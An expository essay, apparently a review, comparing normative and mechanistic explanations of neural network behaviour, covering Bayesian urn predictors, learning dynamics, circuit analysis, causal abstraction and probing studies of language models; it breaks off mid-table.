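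A similar test works for the generalising predictor. In the original experiment, every mix was equally likely, and the best rule added one to each count. If the researchers drew many two-colour urns from a distribution that favoured even mixes, the best rule might add five instead. After the same four balls, the best prediction would move from 4/6, or 67%, to 8/14, or 57%. A network that added one only because of a quirk of its architecture would stay at 67%.

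Researchers could also test the timing of the switch between the two predictors. They could estimate the urn formula's three parameters on one set of urns, then use the same values to predict the switching time for another set. In the earlier invented example, halving the loss difference while keeping the same complexity penalty would move the switch from 40,000 steps to 160,000. As a control, they could use the same number of new urns from the same distribution, which should hardly affect the timing.

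Several results would count against the claim that the network behaves as it does because that is optimal:

- Its predictions stay the same when the best predictions change.
- They change by the amount that a simpler strategy implies.
- Networks that differ only in their random starting weights settle on different strategies.
- A change that leaves the best predictions alone, such as a new schedule for the learning rate, alters the network's strategy.

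Some of the stalled urn networks moved on when Wurgaft and colleagues reduced the learning rate gradually, which is a result of the last kind. The optimum can't be the whole explanation for those networks.

Even if a network passes all these tests, the optimum is not itself a cause of the network's behaviour. Training only makes small changes to the weights that lower the loss, without using the best predictor. "Because it is optimal" must therefore be shorthand for the claim that if the best solution were different, training would produce a correspondingly different network.

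### Retraining experiments so far

The urn formula fitted well across all the networks that Wurgaft and colleagues trained, but only with parameters estimated separately for each map of behaviour. If one set of parameters predicted all the maps, that would be much stronger evidence.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on regression problems, varying the number of tasks from one to 32,768. With up to 128 tasks, the networks ended near the memorising predictor, though those with 16 to 128 tasks first approached ridge regression, the generalising predictor for this problem. With 182 or 256 tasks they ended between the two predictors, and with 362 or more they ended near ridge regression.

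The experiment also bears on the worry that researchers may see two predictors in the data only because they were looking for them. Carroll and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the predictions of all the networks throughout training. They left the two ideal predictors out of the analysis, but the second most important direction still corresponded to the difference between memorising and ridge regression. The first two directions together captured only 27.5% of the variation, so although the contrast is real, it leaves out much of what the networks did.

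Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, changed the objective instead of the data. They trained two copies of a transformer on the same kinds of problem. One copy had to predict the answer to a new question from the examples so far, while the other had to give the answer to a question already among the examples. To stop the second copy from looking up the answer, they first compressed the examples into a short summary.

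A network does best on the first objective by finding the underlying pattern, and on the second by fitting the examples as closely as possible, including their noise. The two copies differed accordingly. Given 15 noisy points, the second copy fitted needlessly complicated curves. It predicted new points less accurately than the first copy when it had few examples, especially on harder problems, but caught up when it had many. The copies had the same architecture and training method, so this is good evidence that the behaviour depends on the objective, though it doesn't show that either copy reached its optimum.

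### Why a known loss function does not settle the matter

Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights to lower the loss, can end well short of the best solution. Elmoznino and colleagues gave several architectures the same next-token objective. In a task based on the game Mastermind, where the network must work out a hidden eight-digit code from scored guesses, only a standard transformer did well. In a task with artificial sequences resembling language, the transformer did worse than Mamba, a different kind of sequence network.

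Each network may have done the best its architecture allowed, but showing this requires separate evidence that no better weights were available. Without that evidence, any failure can be called a limit of the architecture, which is the same freedom that critics objected to in psychology.

Architecture does not always matter this much. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) cite image generators with different architectures that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. We would expect the generators to agree if the data and objective determined their behaviour, but they could also agree because their architectures share a bias, which is how Simon and colleagues interpret the result.

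Two networks can both reach a perfect training loss and still behave differently on new inputs. In the image-labelling task, copying and memorising fit the training sequences equally well, so no one could have predicted from the loss alone that the networks of Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues would settle on the hybrid strategy.

Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale. Elmoznino and colleagues found that GPT-4 did worse at Mastermind than a rule that only reported how often each answer had come up so far. Whether the same weights meet a standard can also depend on the prompt. Ku and colleagues describe language models that chose among gambles almost perfectly when they reasoned step by step, but erratically when they did not.

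Finally, most commercial models are trained on more than one objective. After next-token training, developers usually train a model further on example conversations, and then on rewards for answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights and may stop long before it has erased the effects of earlier training, so the finished model may not be optimal for any one objective. Next-token prediction can explain habits that survive the later training, but it can't be used to predict which ones will. A theorist could combine all the objectives into one, but would then have to decide how much each should count.

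### Learning dynamics as a third kind of explanation

A theory of learning dynamics describes how the weights change during training. It might connect an argument about the best solution to a description of the trained network's mechanism by showing why many small reductions in loss lead to nearly optimal behaviour.

#### Loss against complexity

Carroll and colleagues draw on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different settings of the weights give the same behaviour. It shows how a Bayesian learner would divide its belief between the weights around one solution, $u$, and those around another, $v$:

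$$\log \frac{P(u)}{P(v)} \approx n\,(\ell_v - \ell_u) + (\lambda_v - \lambda_u)\log n$$

Here $n$ is the number of training samples, $\ell$ is a solution's loss, and $\lambda$ is its local learning coefficient, which is roughly the number of parameters the solution effectively uses. The coefficient is low when many nearby weight settings work almost as well.

Suppose ridge regression has a loss 0.01 higher than memorising but a coefficient 20 lower. The log odds then favour ridge by 128 after 1,000 samples and by 84 after 10,000, are nearly even at 20,000, and favour memorising by 188 at 40,000. The urn formula has the same trade-off, but its complexity penalty is fixed and its evidence accumulates ever more slowly.

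Carroll and colleagues estimated complexity from the trained networks by measuring how much the loss rose for nearby weights, rather than inferring it from compressed code or from the behaviour they wanted to explain. As expected, the complexity of the memorising networks increased with the number of tasks, and it passed that of ridge regression at about the point where the temporary approach to ridge began. Above 32 tasks, the memorising networks' complexity unexpectedly stopped rising. The researchers suggest that those networks may have memorised only approximately.

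The measurements support the idea that loss and complexity compete, but they don't explain why this competition should shape training by gradient descent, because the formula describes Bayesian inference. Carroll and colleagues say that some unknown principle must make training resemble Bayesian inference. In theory, networks should also always move away from ridge regression eventually, but those trained on the most tasks never did. The researchers consider limited capacity, too little training and a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference as explanations, but don't reach a conclusion.

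Training can also move from a complex solution to a simpler one, as in grokking, where a network first memorises its training examples and only much later finds a simpler, general solution. The two main terms of the formula do not account for a move to lower complexity, although Carroll and colleagues say the smaller terms they left out might.

#### Next-token prediction and short codes

Elmoznino and colleagues call their theory normative, and it concerns the objective more than the dynamics. It is based on prequential coding, which compresses data by predicting each item from the earlier ones. Encoding an item with predicted probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the total code length of a sequence equals its total next-token loss.

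For red, red, red, blue, the add-one rule gives the balls that appear probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1/5, for a total loss of 4.3 bits. Using the rule's final estimate, 67% red, from the start would reduce the loss to 3.3 bits. The extra bit is roughly the loss from having to learn the proportion along the way. A learner that picks up the pattern from few examples loses less, so training on next-token loss favours learners that find simple patterns quickly.

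This clarifies what the best in-context learner would do, but it does not explain why the urn networks generalise first. The memorising predictor has the lower loss on the training urns and therefore the shorter code. The generalising predictor can have the shorter total code only if we also count the length of the learner's program. Simplicity in Elmoznino and colleagues' theory mainly concerns the pattern a network infers from one sequence, while the urn formula requires a preference for simple strategies in the weights.

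Prequential coding does not give a neutral measure of simplicity either. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) states that code length depends on the learning algorithm, including its architecture, optimiser and starting weights. The same solution may therefore be simple for one network and complicated for another.

#### A case with an exact solution

Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, solve the training equations directly instead of using the analogy with Bayesian inference. They can do this because their transformer is very simple. It has only one layer, and its attention, the operation that combines information across the sequence, has no non-linear step. They also assume that the inputs and tasks vary along the same set of directions.

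The network then learns each direction along an S-shaped curve, and the time this takes falls roughly with the square of the input variance. If one direction has four times the variance of another, the network learns it in about a sixteenth of the time. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted similar curves from Bayesian odds, but these curves result from gradient descent with no prior and no penalty for complexity. An S-shaped curve is therefore weak evidence that training approximates Bayesian inference.

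The solution also shows where training ends. When the input is a single number with variance 1, the network multiplies each example's input by its answer, averages the products over $N$ examples, and scales the result by a learned factor. Mainali and Teixeira's formula gives a final factor of $N/(N+2)$, which is 0.83 for ten examples and 0.98 for a hundred. This factor gives the lowest expected loss the network can reach. But the tasks contain no noise, so dividing a single answer by its input would give the multiplier exactly. Because the network cannot divide, the best solution it can reach is worse than the best solution to the task.

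For this network, the dynamics support a resource-rational claim about the final behaviour, but they explain the order of learning without any need for optimality. They can't explain the urn puzzle, because the final weights don't depend on the particular training tasks and the network therefore has no memorising solution to switch to. Mainali and Teixeira found similar signs of learning in stages in more realistic transformers, but the resemblance was only qualitative.

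#### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are the beginnings of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. They compare it to physics, and the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology. They are confident partly because researchers can measure so much. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden", they write, and the difficulty lies in its complexity.

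This programme is compatible with normative explanations. Simon and colleagues think it plausible that parts of a network carry out something like probabilistic inference, but they expect the training process to explain why. They make the same point about theories of learning as compression, which still need an account of how the architecture and training achieve that compression.

Both assumptions behind the urn formula touch on unsolved problems. Nobody can yet reliably predict the exponents of loss curves from first principles. It is also unknown whether training generally minimises some measure of complexity and, if so, whether that measure is program length, circuit size, the size of the weights or something else. A theory that solved both problems could predict $\alpha$ and $\beta$ before anyone looked at the urn networks' behaviour. If those predictions were wrong, the fitted formula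 would still describe what the networks do, but its explanation of why they do it would fail.

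## Mechanistic explanations and how they are tested

A mechanistic explanation of a network's behaviour has to identify the network's parts, what each one does, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. The urn formula predicts the behaviour without identifying any of the parts.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as a field that seeks model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable explanations of neural networks.

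A model-level explanation is about the network alone. For a language model, it explains the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens, not the software that picks one of those tokens or runs a web search for the model. An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of someone explaining that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. This explanation gives causes in order, but it isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist. The log odds in the urn formula would also fail this condition unless someone found a part of the network that encoded them.

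A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the process from input to output without gaps. For example, a metal rod expands when heated because its atoms vibrate faster, which increases the space between them. The law that metals expand when heated is not a causal-mechanistic explanation, because it leaves out this process. Neither is a statement of purpose, such as that the heart exists to pump blood. Normative explanations are closer to statements of purpose, so even a correct one is not mechanistic under this definition. An explanation is falsifiable if some possible result would count against it.

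Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a complete record of the network's arithmetic on a given input is always available as a correct explanation. This record is far too long to help anyone, so the researcher has to decide what to leave out.

### Testing an induction head

An induction head finds an earlier match in a sequence and copies what followed it. It is a good test case because the simplest version of the mechanism needs only two parts, both of them attention heads. Attention heads move information from one position in a sequence to another, and each layer of a transformer usually has several.

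Suppose the input is "A red B blue C green", then some filler, then B again, and the network predicts "blue". The hypothesis is that an attention head in an early layer adds to each position a record of the previous token, so the activations at "blue" include "preceded by B". At the final B, a head in a later layer then attends to the position whose record matches B and raises the score of the token there. The organisation matters because the matching head would have no records to match if it came first.

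To find out whether the record exists, researchers can train a probe, a simple model that reads a quantity from a network's activations. Here the probe would receive the activations at each colour and name the letter before it. Guessing among three letters would be right 33% of the time, so if the probe is right 95% of the time on new lists, the activations contain the information. The network may still not use it. A powerful probe may also have learned to work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations, so researchers often check how well the same probe can learn arbitrary labels.

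Activation patching tests whether the record affects the answer. Researchers run the network on a second list, "B red A blue C green", followed by the same filler and B. They rerun the original list, but replace the early head's output at "red" and "blue" with its output from the second run. The patched records now have B before "red", although the input still has B before "blue". If the hypothesis is right, the network should now predict "red".

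Researchers often measure such effects in logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose blue's logit leads red's by 3 on the original list, but trails by 3 on the second list and by 2.4 after the patch. The patch has produced (3 + 2.4)/(3 + 3), or 90%, of the full change. This is good evidence that later parts of the network use the record, but it doesn't identify those parts. A patch can also create a combination of activations that no real input produces, and so work through a pathway that is normally inactive.

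Removing a part tests whether the behaviour depends on it. In *ObserverBench*, Erramilli (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 language model, using lists of pairs like the one above. Erramilli ranked the model's 784 attention heads by how strongly they focused on the right answer, removed each of the top 32 in turn, and selected eight to test together. Removing a head meant replacing its output with its average on other prompts. On 256 new prompts, removing all eight reduced the right answer's lead over two wrong ones by 3.45 on average, which typically divides its probability relative to the average wrong answer by about 32. Removing eight similar heads from the same layers reduced the lead by only 0.17, so the larger drop was not simply the result of disabling eight heads.

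If disabling some attention heads has a large effect, that doesn't prove the heads perform the operation in the hypothesis. Taking the fuse out of a radio stops the music, but the fuse doesn't produce the music. A small effect doesn't prove that a head normally does nothing, because another head may take over. For example, in GPT-2 small, an older language model, some heads normally promote "Bob" as the next word after "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to". When researchers disable those heads, backup heads compensate.

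The last step is to test the explanation on inputs that weren't used to find the mechanism, such as new letters, longer lists or a wider gap between the two Bs. An explanation that held only for the original prompts would fail this test. Erramilli's lists had two lengths and two gap sizes. But success on lists doesn't show what the same heads do in ordinary prose, and Erramilli doesn't claim to have found the complete copying circuit.

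Several of these results are needed together to show that a network *represents* something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's definition, under which activations represent a property if a probe can read it from them, removing the information harms performance, and a patch can make the network treat an input as having the property when it does not.

### Measuring how well a circuit fits

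A circuit is the set of parts that a researcher believes is responsible for a behaviour. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues used three measures to evaluate their circuit for the Alice-and-Bob sentences. Let $M$ be the whole network, $C$ the proposed circuit, and $F$ the average lead of the right answer when only the named parts work normally and the rest give their average output.

- The circuit is faithful if it performs like the whole network, so that $\lvert F(M) - F(C) \rvert$ is small.
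- It is complete if the two still perform alike after the same damage, so that $\lvert F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K) \rvert$ is small for every set of parts $K$ that one could remove from the circuit.
- It is minimal if every part $v$ matters in at least one situation, so that $\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) \rvert$ is large for some $K$.

Here are some invented leads for a network with a record-keeping head, a copying head and a backup head:

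| | Whole network | Circuit without the backup head | Circuit with the backup head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Copying head removed | 3.0 | 0.1 | 2.9 |

The circuit is incomplete without the backup head, even though it looks faithful because its lead is within 0.2 of the network's. When we remove the copying head from both, the network still has a lead of 3.0 while the circuit has almost none. Including the backup head in the circuit reduces the gap between them to 0.1. The backup head belongs in the circuit because it adds 2.8 to the lead when the copying head is absent. It would seem superfluous if we tested it only with the copying head in place, where it adds 0.1.

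Checking completeness fully is rarely practical, because a circuit of 20 parts has over a million possible subsets. Researchers have to sample them.

All three measures compare outputs, so they test what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness. They distinguish this from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the intermediate steps of the explanation to match the network's activations at each layer. The two programs described earlier for the two-urn problem make identical predictions, but one multiplies likelihoods and the other stores the number of reds minus the number of blues. A description of one would therefore be behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful to the other.

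### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction compares the intermediate steps of an algorithm with those of a network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if one can pair its variables with activations in the network so that matching interventions on both have matching effects.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task whose input is two pairs of items. The correct output is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one does. One possible algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair matches, and then compares the two results.

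Take the input star, star, sun, moon. The left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the output is "no". In a second input, moon, sun, star, star, the left pair doesn't match. If we carry only that result over to the first input, neither pair counts as matching, and the algorithm's output becomes "yes". To test the network, we carry over the activations that supposedly hold the same result and see whether its output also becomes "yes". Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree:

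$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[N(b_i,\, V \leftarrow s_i) = A(b_i,\, V \leftarrow s_i)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the network's output, $A$ is the algorithm's output, $b_i$ is the original input, and $V \leftarrow s_i$ means that the intermediate result $V$ comes from a second input $s_i$. The term in brackets is 1 when the outputs agree and 0 when they don't. If they agree on 930 of 1,000 swaps, the IIA is 93%. But if the left pair matches in a randomly chosen half of the inputs, half the swaps replace the old result with an identical one, so a network that solved the task but was unaffected by any swap would still score 50%.

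The result may not be located in a few identifiable neurons, so researchers often train a mapping that expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They then swap some of those coordinates and convert the activations back. The mapping is usually linear, roughly a rotation.

### Many explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether only one explanation of a network will pass such tests. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to compute XOR, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or looking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

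Méloux and colleagues searched in two ways. Starting from the network, they ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit as logic gates in every way consistent with the activations, which gave an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. Starting from algorithms instead, they tested two and found 159 mappings onto the network with an IIA of 100%, with at least one for each algorithm.

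One neuron can have several labels. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. A researcher who treats everything above 0.5 as "on" will call it an OR gate, and one who sets the threshold at 1.5 will call it an AND gate. It is better described as counting the inputs that are 1, which covers both labels. Part of the huge total may therefore come from allowing only on-off labels, but the 85 circuits also differ in which parts they include.

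The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The earlier layers were too large to search, so the number for the whole network is unknown.

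One reply is that the search that started from circuits used too weak a test, because it required a circuit to reproduce the behaviour but not to be complete. If two separate circuits in a network can each compute XOR, neither is complete, because removing it leaves the other working. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria of this kind, under which a researcher would have to justify leaving a component out. Nobody has shown that such criteria would leave only one explanation. Choosing the simplest candidate did not leave only one in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an explanation.

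Another reply is that uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, noting that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. But accepting incompatible explanations because they are useful means giving up the ontic condition, or at least the claim to know which explanation meets it.

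Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a unique internal explanation, and that researchers can have good reason to think they have found roughly the right one. They adapt the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that a theory's success would be miraculous if it were not approximately true. Likewise, it would be a remarkable coincidence if a wrong explanation correctly predicted the activations at every layer and survived interventions. Their standard is stricter than circuit error. However, passing it is much weaker evidence when a researcher has searched through thousands of candidates than when they stated a single hypothesis in advance.

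The XOR networks are also tiny, and large language models may be different. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scales has to show that it does.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task can pass the swap test perfectly on any network that solves the task, given some further assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as sentences are. No layer may lose information about the input, and every layer must be able to produce every output. The network must also have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

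The proof relies on the mapping to carry out the algorithm's computation. If every input produces a different pattern of activations, a complicated enough mapping can serve as a lookup table. For each swap, it can identify the inputs from their patterns and supply activations that make the rest of the network output what the algorithm would. The IIA is then 100% even if the network does nothing resembling the algorithm.

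The proof establishes that such a mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned mapping would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained mappings and tested them on held-out examples. On the task with two pairs, a linear mapping did well in the early layers of a trained network but much worse in the third. With a non-linear mapping, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent evidence about where the network stored its intermediate results disappeared. The most complicated mapping reached over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

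They repeated the test on Pythia, a family of language models, with sentences like the one about Alice and Bob. The algorithm identifies the order of the names, then picks the right name. Only the two larger models they tested had learned the task, but with a non-linear mapping, the algorithm perfectly matched even randomly initialised models of every size.

An algorithm that copies the first item and then computes the answer in a single step was harder to fit in practice, staying near 50% with every mapping. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear mapping was too small to fit it.

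The obvious solution is to allow only linear mappings, which can still distinguish a trained network from a random one. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear mappings came close to a perfect score only late in training, roughly as the model learned to do the task. But there is strong evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, and a linear mapping could miss it. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because there is no agreed way to decide how complicated a mapping may be. Researchers who used probes had the same argument years earlier and proposed controls for memorisation and measures of a probe's complexity, but never settled on one answer.

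### Predicting the effects of edits

A researcher who has found the right parts should be able to predict what happens when someone changes them in new ways. ObserverBench includes tests of this kind. One test used 13 attention heads from the known Alice-and-Bob circuit in GPT-2 small, including the backup heads and two that suppress the right answer. Erramilli measured the effect of removing 160 combinations of these heads, then predicted the effect of removing 320 other combinations.

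A model that added up one effect per head was wrong by 0.49 logits on average. Allowing for interactions between the groups of heads reduced the error to 0.39. The improvement was proportionally larger for the eight copying heads in Qwen2.5-7B, where Erramilli used half of the 256 possible combinations to predict the other half. Including interactions between pairs of heads reduced the average error there from 0.121 to 0.040. A list of important heads is not enough to predict the effects of edits accurately, because each head's contribution depends on which others are working.

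In GPT-2 small, better predictions of the average effect did not reliably lead to better edits. Suppose the aim is to lower the right answer's lead by 1 on every prompt. One edit does this, while another lowers the lead by 0 on half the prompts and by 2 on the rest. Both have an average effect of 1, but the second misses the target by 1 on every prompt. When Erramilli trained a model to predict the size of the miss instead, the edits it selected missed by 18.5% less than those selected using the predicted average effect, and by 10.9% less than making no edit. But when the target was 0.5, making no edit was better.

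The tests cover two models and narrow sets of prompts. An account can also pass them without explaining the mechanism. The interaction model statistically summarizes what happens when heads are missing, but doesn't describe what any head does.

Other benchmarks test whether researchers can find the right parts of a network. Erramilli mentions MIB (2025), which tests methods for locating circuits, and InterpBench (2024), which uses partly artificial transformers whose structure researchers know. Knowing the structure lets researchers mark a proposed circuit as right or wrong, which is usually impossible for an ordinary network. But a method may recover a circuit that someone built into a network and still fail on the less orderly circuits that ordinary training produces.

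### Choices open to the researcher

Critics of Bayesian psychology objected that modellers could choose a prior to suit the data. Someone who explains a network mechanistically has similar freedom to choose the mapping between activations and variables, as well as the baseline, the inputs and the metric.

The baseline is whatever replaces a part that the researcher removes. In the Qwen experiment, replacing heads with their average output made the eight copying heads look 20 times as important as the controls. Replacing them with zeros made them look about 8 times as important, mainly because replacing the controls with zeros did more damage than replacing them with their averages. The copying heads mattered more than the controls with both baselines, but a head with a smaller effect might pass the test with one baseline and fail it with the other.

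Erramilli's explanation applies only to prompts on which the model already does well. The original plan was to run the experiment only if the model chose the right answer out of three on at least 95% of prompts. The model did so on 93%, so Erramilli stopped and designed a second version, which kept only prompts that the model answered correctly by a clear margin. About 85% of the new prompts qualified. Before this selection, the right answer was the model's most probable next token, out of its whole vocabulary, on just 24% of prompts. Erramilli fixed the new rule before looking for heads, so the rule could not be adjusted to suit the results.

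A circuit can score well on one metric and badly on another. Suppose a network gives blue, red and green probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, and a proposed circuit gives them 40%, 35% and 25%. Both favour blue, so a metric that counts only the top answer rates the circuit as perfect. But blue's logit lead over red falls from 2.89 to 0.13, a loss of 95%. The appropriate metric depends partly on what the explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a less precise explanation than someone who must guarantee that a safety-critical system will behave as intended.

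## Networks explained in both ways

Suppose two programs estimate the probability that the next ball drawn from an urn of red and blue balls is red. The first adds one to the number of reds so far and divides by the number of draws plus two, as the generalising predictor does. The second looks up the same answers in a table of 511 entries, one for every possible sequence of up to eight balls. The programs therefore behave identically on any test with eight balls or fewer. Given a longer sequence, the second program looks up only the last eight balls, and the two programs disagree about every sequence of nine. After one blue ball and then eight reds, for example, counting gives red a probability of 9/11, or 82%, while the table gives 9/10, or 90%.

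This table fails a test at length nine, but a table with 1,023 answers would pass. A table that covered sequences of up to 100 balls would need more than 10³⁰ entries, far more than any network has weights, so size eventually rules tables out. It doesn't rule out alternative procedures that are compact. In the two-urn problem, a program that multiplies likelihoods and one that stores only the number of red balls minus the number of blue balls give the same answers at every length.

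In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), a small transformer learned to predict sequences of 20 tokens from a process with hidden states, and its uncertainty differed from the exact Bayesian value by an average of only 0.000075 bits. Even such a close match doesn't show which procedure the network uses, so the researchers also ran it on sequences up to 2.5 times as long.

A normative explanation can be right about everything a network does without identifying the mechanism, but it may still predict something about that mechanism. If a network must track some quantity to reach the optimum, researchers can look for that quantity in its activations. They have compared the best solution with a network's internals in at least four kinds of task.

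### A language model trained to imitate a Bayesian

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, set four requirements for counting a language model as a Bayesian decision maker. The model must act like one, represent the beliefs that Bayes' rule prescribes, use those beliefs, and compute its choices from them in the right way.

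Their task, taken from Qiu and colleagues, is to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, price and number of stops. It recommends one and then learns which one the user preferred. The user gives each feature a fixed weight, which the model has to infer. An ideal Bayesian assistant starts with a prior over the possible weights, updates it after each choice, and recommends the flight with the highest expected utility, which is the flight's average score over the weights the user might have. Even this assistant picks the user's favourite only 81% of the time in the last round, because the four earlier choices don't fully reveal the weights.

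The researchers compared two versions of Gemma-2 9B, a 2024 language model, that Qiu and colleagues had trained further, one on the ideal assistant's recommendations (Bayes-trained) and the other on users' true choices (truth-trained). On new conversations, the Bayes-trained model agreed with the assistant 84% of the time and the truth-trained model 69% of the time, while the original model stayed near chance (33%). The Bayes-trained model's mistakes were also more sensible. When it was wrong, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the truth-trained model.

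A correct recommendation doesn't show that the assistant's belief about the user is correct. Suppose a user cares only about price and duration, and cares twice as much about one as the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, flight A has a price of 0.2 and a duration of 0.9, and flight B has a price of 0.8 and a duration of 0.2. With weights of −1 for price and −0.5 for duration, A scores −0.65 and B scores −0.90. With the weights reversed, A scores −1.00 and B scores −0.60. The assistant should recommend A whenever it is more than about 62% sure that the user cares more about price, so it would give the same advice at 65% confidence as at 99%.

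#### Whether the beliefs are there

The Bayes-trained model was trained only on the assistant's recommendations, not the beliefs behind them, but probes still recovered those beliefs, starting between layers 15 and 25. Tsvilodub and colleagues measured the probes' error as a divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match exactly. For the belief before the last recommendation, the best probes had an error of 0.25 in the Bayes-trained model and 0.40 in the truth-trained model. A probe that treated all weights as equally likely would have scored between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature.

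But decoding a model's beliefs more accurately was not associated with a better policy, which is the set of probabilities the model gave to the three flights. A regression on how well the probe recovered the belief and which model it was explained only 2% of the variation in how far the policy was from the assistant's. With a probe for the policy itself, the figure was 46%. The flight example suggests one reason, since a belief can be quite wrong without changing the advice. An accurate belief can also go with a poor choice if two flights are nearly equally good.

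#### Whether the model uses them

The researchers tested whether the model used a belief by replacing it. For each feature, they averaged the activations from the 500 conversations in which the assistant's belief about that feature was strongest, for example that the user wanted a short flight. They blended this average in equal parts with the model's activations at 33 positions and eight layers. Then they checked whether the model changed its recommendation when, and only when, the assistant would have. A model that never changed its recommendation would score 50%.

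The Bayes-trained model scored 77% and the truth-trained model 52%. Random patterns of the same size had almost no effect. Probes could still read the belief in the upper layers, but editing it there changed nothing, so a quantity may remain readable in layers where the network no longer uses it. When the Bayes-trained model failed the test, it usually kept its old recommendation. When it did change its recommendation in a case where it should have, it picked the right flight about 84% of the time.

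The researchers then swapped beliefs between the models. The Bayes-trained model's patterns raised the truth-trained model's score from 52% to 61%, and the truth-trained model's patterns lowered the Bayes-trained model's score from 77% to 61%. They conclude that the Bayes-trained model has better beliefs and also uses them better. However, they chose the layers and positions to suit the Bayes-trained model, which weakens the comparison because the truth-trained model might respond to an edit somewhere else.

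#### Whether it computes with them correctly

To test the last requirement, Tsvilodub and colleagues decoded each model's beliefs and put them into the ideal assistant's formula for expected utility. With the Bayes-trained model's beliefs, the formula's recommendations matched the ideal assistant's 86% of the time, barely more than the model's own 84%. With the truth-trained model's beliefs, they matched 78% of the time, nine points more than the model's own recommendations did. The truth-trained model therefore seems to contain information that it doesn't use in its recommendations.

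However, similar accuracy doesn't show that the Bayes-trained model calculates expected utility. The formula's choice probabilities differed from the model's, and the researchers accept that they tested this step only from the outside. The results also vary between models. In Qwen-2.5 7B, replacing beliefs worked hardly better than chance. The formula improved the Bayes-trained version by seven points and the truth-trained version by six, so the contrast between them disappeared.

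Under Bayes' rule, a reasoner reaches the same posterior whether it updates after every round or combines all the evidence at the end, so an argument about the best recommendation can't predict how a network combines the evidence. The researchers blocked some of the attention between rounds so that information could flow in only one of these ways. The Bayes-trained model's agreement with the assistant fell from 84% to 68% when it could only combine evidence at the end, and to 56% when it could only update round by round. Its own method is apparently closer to combining evidence at the end, but doesn't quite match either.

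### Circuits for memorising and generalising

Wurgaft and colleagues identified the urn networks' strategies from their predictions alone. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced similar strategies to parts of a network. Their tasks were Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. They fixed a set of chains with ten symbols each, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from them, and compared the networks with four Bayesian predictors:

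| | Uses how often each symbol appears | Uses which symbol follows which |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising | Identifies the chain from symbol frequencies, then uses its stored probabilities | Identifies the chain from neighbouring pairs, then uses its stored probabilities |
| Generalising | Predicts each symbol as often as it has appeared | Predicts what has followed the current symbol so far |

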